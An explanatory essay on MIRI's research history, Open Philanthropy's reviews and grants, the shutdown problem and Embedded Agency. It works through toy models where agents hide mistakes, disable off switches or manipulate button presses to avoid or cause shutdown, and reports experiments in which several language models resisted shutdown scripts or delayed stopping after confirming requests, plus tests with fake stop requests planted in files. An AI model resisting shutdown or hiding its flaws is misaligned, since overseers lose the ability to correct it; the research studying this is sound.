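The reviewer thought the published argument didn't establish the theorem, but suspected that somebody could repair it "with considerable effort". Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's three authors, wrote a clarification that dealt with the first and third problems, and MIRI added it to the paper by September. Soares doesn't mention the threshold in his reply, and neither document records whether the reviewer accepted the repair.

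This is still a good example of useful feedback. The reviewer didn't need to share MIRI's intuitions, or even care about alignment, to point to the exact steps that failed. The authors then knew what to fix.

### The standard algorithm and the gamblers

The same reviewer asked why the paper didn't use the standard method of weighting experts, "the simplest algorithm of all". This algorithm gives an expert with a total loss of $L$ so far a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta L}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.

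Anyone can check the arithmetic of the coin-toss example with which Soares answered. The first toss determines one result, the second determines ten, the third a hundred, and so on. The forecaster must predict all the results of a toss before seeing any of them. The loss on each prediction is the square of the error, so someone who always says 50% loses 0.25 each time. Suppose the first three tosses are tails and the fourth is heads:

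| Expert | Loss on tosses 1–3 (111 predictions) | Loss on toss 4 (1,000 predictions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 27.75 | 250 | 277.75 |
| Always heads | 111 | 0 | 111 |
| Always tails | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The coins are fair, so always saying 50% is the best strategy. But "always heads" has just won more on the fourth toss than it lost on the first three combined. With a learning rate of 0.1, it now has about 17 million times the weight of "always 50%". The algorithm therefore gives heads a probability of almost 100% on the fifth toss, and repeats this prediction 10,000 times before it gets any feedback.

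One possible fix is to give later predictions less weight, so that each toss counts about equally. Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out that the problem returns in an environment with much longer runs, where the $k$th toss determines $10^{10^k}$ results. They thought adjusting the learning rate separately for each environment would amount to writing the right answer into the algorithm.

Soares had a good answer to the question about the algorithm. The second outside reviewer had a different doubt about the example. The paper claims that even the best forecaster can have high regret, meaning that it loses much more than its best rival, but this reviewer believed that the forecaster's regret would vanish on average.

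Both claims can be true, depending on when one chooses the rival. "Always 50%" is expected to beat either gambler if chosen in advance, because each gambler loses an average of 0.5 per prediction. But after every toss, one of the gamblers is far ahead. The revised paper compares the forecaster with whichever rival has done best so far and takes the average, so its claim holds. Soares didn't discuss this point and wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of the second review.

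### How difficult was the work, and did it matter?

The two reviewers also disagreed about how difficult the delays paper was. The second reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The first, who had gone through the faulty lemma in detail, thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof.

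The disagreement over *Inductive Coherence* was about what counts as an achievement. A reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, which makes it useless in practice. Soares replied that he was comparing it with ideal methods such as Solomonoff's, which no computer can carry out, so "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. The reviewer had also asked why inductive coherence was the right property to want, a question no proof could answer.

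Open Philanthropy described the reviewed work, apart from the theorem-proving paper, as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". From its discussion with the advisers, it concluded that the total output was about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison roughly summarized a conversation about productivity and was not an estimate of what the results were worth.

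The adviser who was most impressed by the theorem-proving paper still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because future AI systems would probably rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than on proving theorems. Soares replied that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. The other adviser who read the paper was also sceptical, but thought it about as promising as other proposals for safety research.

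An adviser made a more specific objection to *Inductive Coherence*. The adviser argued that a system can miss some patterns and still be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately, but that a coherent system might treat a false claim as certain today, as long as it would eventually correct the error. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a common training algorithm's tendency to overestimate the value of situations. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

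Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. It considered its overall judgement of the work's relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

Open Philanthropy recommended \$500,000 for one year rather than the \$1.5 million a year it had considered. Some of its reasons had little to do with the papers. It gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem early and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. It also thought that if it had underestimated the research, few other funders would support the work.

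### Simple ideas and mathematical intuition

Yudkowsky had argued before the review that difficult mathematics was the wrong thing to look for. In an email that Soares published with his comments, he illustrated how progress happens with the example of an AI's off switch. At first, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. Then somebody realises that utility indifference, one of the problems on the 2014 agenda, is an open problem. A solution that assumes unlimited computing power comes later, and a practical one much later. Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky considered it a lot of progress because people who knew about it knew what they had to fix.

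He expected the techniques that eventually mattered to have very simple cores that would take about three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, he took that as a sign that its researchers were still "flailing around". He thought most of the benefit came from posing problems crisply enough for people to see that they were open.

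If Yudkowsky was right, saying that a graduate student could derive a result in two days isn't much of a criticism. But plenty of worthless ideas are also simple, so an outsider needs some other way to recognise the good ones. The two papers on logical uncertainty didn't do well by Yudkowsky's standard either. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, who was researching decisions with limited computation, still couldn't see why anyone should want the properties in the paper. An adviser couldn't tell from the delays paper why it needed such a strong form of convergence.

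Soares had another explanation for the disagreement. MIRI's researchers usually chose problems by looking for places where the best existing theory of reasoning broke down and following up the ones that seemed promising, rather than by imagining a disaster and working backwards. That choice depended on "inchoate mathematical intuitions", and he had found the reasoning behind them very difficult to pass on. He hoped these intuitions would become easier to judge once MIRI had a longer record of solving problems, or failing to. Until then, even outsiders who could check MIRI's proofs had to take its choice of problems largely on trust.

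Logical induction was the first big addition to that record. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. But it was more confident than the reviewers that the April papers had been steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction. It suggested that either it had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard to see from the papers alone. One adviser had come close to seeing it, and thought the conflict between MIRI's two notions of good reasoning might be more interesting than *Inductive Coherence* itself. The adviser wrote, "I could imagine that panning out".

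### Dewey's essay and the replies

In 2017 Dewey published an essay explaining his own doubts. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that it would be dangerous to build advanced AI without understanding how it reasons. But he gave only a 10% probability to this kind of research significantly helping to build aligned systems, even if it became highly mature. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He also thought it more promising to train systems on human examples of good reasoning, an approach based largely on Christiano's ideas.

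Dewey considered whether poor communication could explain why so few AI researchers supported MIRI's work. He doubted that it was the whole explanation, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and some had praised the theorem-proving paper. He did think something like this had happened in decision theory, where the profession had mostly ignored MIRI's work but a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it convinced him that it was a significant advance. He knew of no similar group of AI researchers who had studied the rest of the work and been convinced by it.

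Soares had separately taken some of the blame for how the discussions went. Early on, Dewey had asked which specific failure would occur if programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer directly when he should have said that MIRI didn't choose problems that way. When Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, Soares found many misunderstandings. Dewey had trouble working out why MIRI had chosen these problems even though he spent 100 hours on the agenda and could question its authors.

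In reply to the essay, Soares compared the mistakes he worried about to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text. The decision seemed minor at the time but caused security problems for decades. He also pointed to Shannon, Turing and Bayes as evidence that basic theory can become useful to engineers. These examples show what successful theory can do, but they don't help much in deciding whether a particular theory will succeed.

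In another reply, a commenter challenged Dewey's comparison, suspecting that Christiano's approach looked more promising mainly because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano partly agreed, but thought his ideas were easier to criticise because he was already writing code and pseudocode for them. He also expected many of the difficulties in his approach to come up in MIRI's.

### The larger grant of 2017

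Dewey had been ambivalent about paying for MIRI to expand its theoretical work. But in October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI \$3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and that MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere.

The main reason was a new outside review. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety had written a "very positive review" of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it was less worried that a large grant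 to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

This was again a single review, and Open Philanthropy said that it would not normally make such a grant on that basis alone. The review showed that at least one highly qualified outsider could read MIRI's theory and think it was excellent. It was much weaker evidence on whether the theory would make AI safer. On balance, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research's value after hearing its advisers' opinions, but it had become more convinced of the weaker claim that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable.

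Open Philanthropy later added \$2,652,500 over two years and wrote on its grant page that the basic pros and cons were similar to before. In 2020 it recommended another \$7,703,750.

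## The shutdown problem: a small problem that outsiders took up

Utility indifference, Yudkowsky's example of a valuable failure, was an attempt to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that switches off when someone presses a button and has no incentive to interfere with the button. Philosophers, game theorists and machine-learning researchers outside MIRI have all worked on the problem, partly because it can be stated in a page.

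Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue them while it is off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

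Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a small formal model, with Yudkowsky and Armstrong as co-authors. The agent takes a first action $a_1$. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, the agent sees which, and it takes a last action $a_2$. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function $U$ that meets five desiderata:

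1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises $U_N$.

Most boxes in the 2014 agenda had no such list.

### Equalising the two cases

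The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and shutting down after a press is worth 1. If the agent behaves openly, the chance of a press is 50%. It can spend 1 unit of utility on hiding its mistakes, which lowers the chance to 10%. Behaving openly is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$, and hiding is worth $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 8.2$, so the agent hides its mistakes.

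Raising the reward for shutdown to 100 causes the opposite problem, because the agent now has an incentive to get its button pressed. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent that can't reach the button itself might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers would press it.

Utility indifference adds a correction term $f$ to the shutdown case:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

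$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first part of $f$ pays the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second part cancels what it expects to get from shutting down. In the example, $f$ is $10 - 1 = 9$ for behaving openly and $9 - 1 = 8$ for hiding:

| First action | Chance of a press | Value without $f$ | Value with $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
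| Behave openly | 50% | 5.5 | $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (1+9) = 10$ |
| Hide mistakes | 10% | 8.2 | $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times (1+8) = 9$ |

The agent now behaves openly, because hiding carries a penalty of 1 and gains it nothing. It also shuts down after the button is pressed, because its last action can't change $f$, which leaves only $U_S$ to maximise.

A newcomer needs little more than basic probability to follow this. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* describes the paper's results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, but its notation as clunky.

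### Where utility indifference fails

Soares and colleagues then showed that their proposal fails the fourth desideratum completely. They imagined an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that adding a stop command lowers normal utility from 10 to 9.9, and that $U_S$ assigns −1,000 to machinery that keeps running after the shutdown button is pressed. The correction for leaving out the command is then $10 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}010$, which cancels the penalty exactly. The agent leaves the command out because doing so is worth 10, compared with 9.9 for adding it. They proved that it would do so however large the penalty and however small the reduction in normal utility.

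The other failure involves a coin toss where normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so the agent expects 5 if it only watches. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so the agent builds the arm, which breaks the third desideratum. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove an existing arm that presses the button after heads, which breaks the second.

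This is harmless with a coin, but a more capable agent could commit to doing damage after every disappointing outcome so that someone would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might repair the second failure. The agent would ask what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what it should expect on learning that nobody had. The building-site failure looked harder to repair because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. It also exposed a conflict among the desiderata. An agent that exactly maximises $U_N$ until the button is pressed won't devote any resources to stop commands, and the fifth desideratum doesn't specify how much it should devote. No one had defined a safe shutdown for an agent halfway through a construction job, either. Stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling the work could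 take days.

### Games, learning and gridworlds

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed what the agent knows by making it unsure how much a human would value its plan. The agent, a robot, can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human can tell which case it is, proposing the plan is worth 6 on average, because the human stops it only if it is harmful. The robot keeps its off switch working because the human has information the robot needs.

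The incentive disappears when the robot is certain what its plan is worth. If the plan is worth 10 and the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, asking is worth 9 and bypassing the human is worth 10. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a MIRIx workshop, worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that it depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended the game to players who can't observe everything.

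*Corrigibility* already contained an objection to this approach. Uncertainty doesn't make an agent correctable if the mistake is in the rule it uses to resolve the uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an uncertain agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

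Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong studied agents that are still learning. Newspapers described their 2016 work on "safe interruptibility" as Google's big red button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, calls that description misleading, since anyone can install a kill switch. The difficulty is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. One solution is to have the operator override the agent's action and have the agent learn with an algorithm such as Q-learning. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent makes its best choice afterwards, so the estimate doesn't fall when the operator overrides that later choice.

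DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into code that could be run. In its off-switch environment, the agent's path to the goal runs through a narrow corridor with a tile where it may freeze, and a button elsewhere disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the agent has a 50% chance of freezing, that the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if it doesn't freeze, and that the detour to the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. Even if a frozen agent scored 0, the direct route would average only 21, so an agent that maximises its average score has a reason to disable the switch.

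This gives a programmer quick and repeatable feedback. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) reports training each agent ten times on the off-switch environment, for 10 million steps per run, with each agent making the same choice about the button in all ten runs. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the gridworlds to language models. But the gridworlds' creators called their measure an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility, because it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

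### The contest and Snyder's impossibility result

In 2022 a project called AI Alignment Awards opened two contests, one on the shutdown problem and one on systems that learn the wrong goal in training. Open Philanthropy recommended \$75,000 for the shutdown contest. Entrants didn't need experience in AI safety. The organisers thought neither problem was precise enough yet for quantitative grading, so they relied on judges who knew the field, including Soares.

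Akash (2023) announced the results that July in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. The two contests had received 118 entries, seven of which won final prizes. In the shutdown contest, Elliott Thornley won \$16,000 and Maximilian Snyder \$11,000. Two other entries won \$6,000 each. In one, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write tests of other models, and found that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. In the other, Elliot Nelson proposed making shutdown attractive to an agent by correcting its beliefs afterwards and possibly putting it back to work.

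Snyder's entry shows how much an outsider can do with a clean statement. He considered two conditions that seem desirable. The first is that if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The second is that if one action is better than another given a press and also better given no press, the agent prefers it, however the two affect the chance of a press. Snyder proved that no agent can always meet both without going round in circles. Four actions are enough to show why:

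| Action | Chance of a press | Utility if pressed | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

The first condition implies that the agent prefers A to B and C to D. The second implies that it prefers B to C and D to A. Together, these preferences form a cycle.

Any proposed solution must therefore give up one of the conditions. Utility indifference gives up the first, because before the button is pressed the agent considers only the "if not" column and so prefers D to C. Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing other proposals, according to the judges' comments in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*.

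### Thornley's theorems

Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, developed half of his entry into *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), a paper for decision theorists published in *Philosophical Studies*. He argued that their training suits the problem, because he expected a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions make the agent shutdownable, and a way to train agents to meet them.

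Soares and colleagues had studied agents that maximise expected utility, but Thornley's First Theorem needs weaker assumptions. Its agent has transitive preferences that don't depend on what else is on offer, looks at least one step ahead, and prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers. It doesn't mind shifts of probability between options it is indifferent between, and it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. If such an agent prefers the outcome when the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers the outcome of a press, it will try to cause one.

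The agent would be safe if it had no preference either way, but the Second Theorem makes this unlikely for a useful agent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. Then it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that long life. The agent can be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life.

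The Third Theorem is about patience. Suppose an agent would give up one fact today for two more tomorrow, so that it prefers 5 facts today and 7 tomorrow over 6 today and 5 tomorrow. If it also prefers 6 today and 5 tomorrow over 6 today and shutdown tomorrow, it must prefer 5 today and 7 tomorrow over 6 today and shutdown tomorrow. It will therefore give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow.

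In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the proof of the First Theorem but denies that it shows much about catastrophes. In the theorem, the agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop would give it evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also mind disobeying. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but doubted that anyone could confirm that the dislike was general and strong enough. They disagree about how well ordinary training works, and a theorem about preferences can't settle that.

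### Incomplete preferences and the coin experiments

Thornley used the theorems to look for an assumption that a useful agent could violate, and chose completeness. Completeness requires an agent, given any two options, either to prefer one or to be exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. For example, someone may have no preference between two careers, and still have none after learning that one pays an extra \$100. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra \$100 would have made them prefer that career.

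Thornley proposed training agents to have such a gap between any two lives in which the button is pressed at different times. The fact-finding agent could then lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefer 5 facts to 4 in lives of the same length. He would train the gaps by repeatedly putting an agent in the same situation and rewarding it for balancing its choices between short and long lives.

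Thornley and colleagues tested this in 2025 on small gridworlds, and Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others extended the work to language models in 2026. In the gridworlds Thorstad describes, the agent collects coins and can make the game longer by pressing a button. The researchers used two measures. With $L$ as the length of the game and $C$ as the number of coins collected,

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l)$$

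$$\text{Usefulness} = \sum_l \Pr(L=l)\,\frac{E(C \mid L=l)}{\text{most coins expected in a game of length } l}$$

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a neutrality of 1. A 90 to 10 split gives about 0.47, and always choosing the same length gives 0. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

He objects that the agents are not very useful in the ordinary sense. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game 100. An agent that picks each game half the time and collects everything available is perfectly useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure, but it averages 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would press the button every time and collect 100. They acknowledged that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

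The experiments are good evidence that training can produce balanced choices. They show less about resistance to shutdown, because a neutral agent in these gridworlds still prolongs the game half the time. Thornley's contest entry relied on two further principles about choices between lotteries to argue that such an agent wouldn't tamper with a real button, and neither measure tests those principles.

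The theorems also gave other philosophers something precise to reject. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an agent the goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes human control, it switches itself off and does no harm. This deliberately breaks the third desideratum, so they had to answer the warning in *Corrigibility* that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button. They argue that this problem is not so serious.

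### Asking language models to stop

Experimenters have also begun to test whether existing models stop on request. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared, so it may largely have been confusion about conflicting instructions.

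In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried to remove that confusion. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work. The model being tested could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from its real operator. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests.

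Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. In a smaller run without the signature check, Qwen's rate on that set was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%.

Some of these failures look like reasonable caution, since the most common reason models gave on the second set was that the request seemed suspicious. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. But caution doesn't explain most of the failures in the developers' sessions, 60.8% of which came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one request on a programming task and still put off stopping because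 it hadn't submitted its finished work.

### What the button leaves out

Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button as a small model of the larger problem of how to build an agent that understands it may be flawed and so has no incentive to resist correction. They never intended to attach buttons to real agents. They said they were "not even close" to formalising the larger problem, and expected the right framework to look nothing like a combination of two utility functions. They also rejected adding penalties for bad behaviour, comparing it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Yudkowsky has since argued that corrigibility goes against the nature of reasoning about consequences. If he is right, someone could meet all five desiderata in the toy model and still not know how to make a capable agent accept correction.

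The toy version was useful because strangers could use it to disagree precisely. Readers can see which condition each of them changed and argue about whether it should have changed. Thornley reduced the five desiderata to three, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses nearly the same three to treat shutdown as a special case of a game in which a robot assists a human. Thorstad dropped the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. Ryan Carey, commenting on the contest results, recommended replacing corrigibility with "shutdown instructability", which begins with obeying an instruction to shut down.

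One drawback of the simplification is that Thornley's three desiderata omit the fourth from Soares and colleagues, about subagents and successors, which they had found the hardest to meet. Thornley noted that his notion of shutdownability is narrower than corrigibility, which also requires an agent to repair its shutdown button and pass the behaviour on to the agents it creates. His contest entry claimed that training could produce these behaviours too, but the neutrality and usefulness metrics don't measure them, and *ShutdownMod* tests only whether a model stops.

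## Embedded Agency, the 2018 introduction, and the dispute over stating problems early

At the start of *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant list ten open problems, including corrigibility. Most of them had been on MIRI's 2014 agenda, but the presentation was new. Garrabrant told readers that the old agenda had looked like a set of separate things MIRI wished it understood about aligning AI, and that the new text repackaged them as parts of one central mystery. MIRI had previously called this mystery "naturalized agency", but computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant.

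Demski and Garrabrant released "Embedded Agency" in 2018 as a short hand-drawn sequence and as a fuller text. A lightly rewritten version followed as a paper in early 2019.

### Alexei and Emmy

"Embedded Agency" opens with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the screen, works the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

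Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. No screen or controller marks where she ends and the world begins. She is smaller than the world, she can think about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant use these four complications to divide the subject into four areas, but warn that the areas are parts of one problem. AIXI is a good theoretical model of an agent like Alexei, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

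Decision theory is the first area. Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can compare what different presses would produce. Emmy will take only one action, and that action is itself a fact about her world, so it isn't clear what it means to say what would have happened if she had acted differently.

The second area, embedded world-models, is about how Emmy can learn when the true description of the world is too big to fit in her head. Many guarantees about learning assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but Emmy thinks it lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time and at first considers the two equally likely. If she has seen $n$ more heads than tails, the odds in favour of 60% are $1.5^n$ to 1. A lead of ten heads makes her 98% sure of 60%, and a lead of ten tails makes her 98% sure of 40%. A fair coin will keep producing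 both leads for as long as she tosses it, so her beliefs never settle.

Her predictions can still be decent. Demski and Garrabrant note that such a learner never does much worse than any of its hypotheses. If Emmy gives a hypothesis a starting weight of 1/8, her total loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most 3 bits. But this guarantee about her predictions doesn't ensure that her beliefs about causes are correct or that her actions are good.

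In robust delegation, an agent hands its goals to a more intelligent successor. The successor has to respect the wishes of an agent that it could easily manipulate and whose concepts may be wrong. One difficulty is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable when somebody optimises for it. Suppose exam scores depend equally on skill and luck, and the top candidate scores 20 points above average. Skill probably accounts for only about 10 of those points, because the top scorer was probably lucky too. A statistician who knows how skill and luck vary can correct for this, but Emmy can't rely on the correction because none of her models is true.

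Subsystem alignment is about keeping Emmy's own parts from working against her. If she wants to save the world, she might set up a part of herself to raise the money. If that part cares only about money, it could propose a plan that looks merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more. Emmy can also create a part with its own goal by accident. When she searches a very large set of programs for one that does a job well, she may pick one that has a different goal from hers and an incentive to hide the difference.

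### The five-and-ten problem in full

Embedded Agency's central example of decision theory is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent takes the five if it can prove that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. One is the agent, and the other is a universe that pays whatever amount the agent outputs.

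The sentence that misleads the agent is "if I output 5, I get 5, and if I output 10, I get 0". There are only two possible outputs, so one can check the sentence against both:

| Actual output | "If I output 5, I get 5" | "If I output 10, I get 0" | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | True, because the condition is false | True |
| 10 | True, because the condition is false | False | False |

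The sentence is true exactly when the agent outputs 5, and the agent would output 5 if it found a proof of the sentence. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Demski and Garrabrant call it a spurious proof.

Experience doesn't correct the mistake. The agent never takes the ten, so it never sees what it would have received.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because they wrote the program to take the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would search for proofs of what both actions lead to, shortest first, and take the action with the better outcome according to the first proof it finds. This agent takes the 10, because the payoffs in such a simple universe are very easy to prove. But suppose the universe is instead a program that makes the same payments after a long and obscure calculation. A proof of the real payoffs must then work through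 the calculation, so the agent first finds a spurious proof that skips it.

Making the agent a little uncertain about what it will do, as people often suggest, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can go through the same bad reasoning within that 95%. Uncertainty can also produce expectations that are well defined but silly. In the text's example, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and the damage is worth −100. The agent expects −90 from going right, so it keeps going left, even though an undamaged agent would do better on the right.

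Another repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. Suppose it plays 1,000 rounds, explores in 2% of them, and picks either bill with equal probability when it explores. Exploring makes it take the larger bill about ten times, so it learns what that bill is worth. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about the ordinary ones.

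This repair works for the bills but fails when an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, or might not think it worth punishing, so the agent's experiments would teach it that stealing pays. But if the agent stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

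What the agent should do seems easy to say from outside because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, anyone who writes down the problem has already divided the world into an agent and a universe with a hole for the agent, "which is most of the work". Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, can't observe that division from inside. They even consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals. But people do manage to take $10 over $5, so Demski and Garrabrant think there is still something about human decisions to explain.

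A newcomer with an idea about counterfactuals can test it on the bills, the two paths and the security guard in an afternoon, and a failure on any of them is informative. But an idea that passes all three might still fail on a fourth. *Embedded Agency* gives no list of cases or general condition that would be enough, so readers have to work out for themselves what would count as a solution. Research on logical uncertainty was in a similar position until the Benford test, which was also only a minimum standard but led to general questions that a proof could settle.

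### What readers understood

Readers on LessWrong were enthusiastic. One said the sequence made them feel they understood MIRI's research for the first time. Another, who had no technical background and was reading it as research for a novel, found it pretty easy to follow. A third, who did not know the formal work well enough to have intuitions about it, found the explanation of MIRI's basic thinking extremely helpful.

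The praise seems deserved. The 2014 agenda presented its problems in boxes, and a reader had to trust that they belonged together. In *Embedded Agency*, the problems follow from simple facts about Emmy, such as her being smaller than her world. The text is weaker as preparation for research. MIRI's page for it lists 51 works for further reading in the order they come up, so a beginner can't tell from it which to read first or which problem to try.

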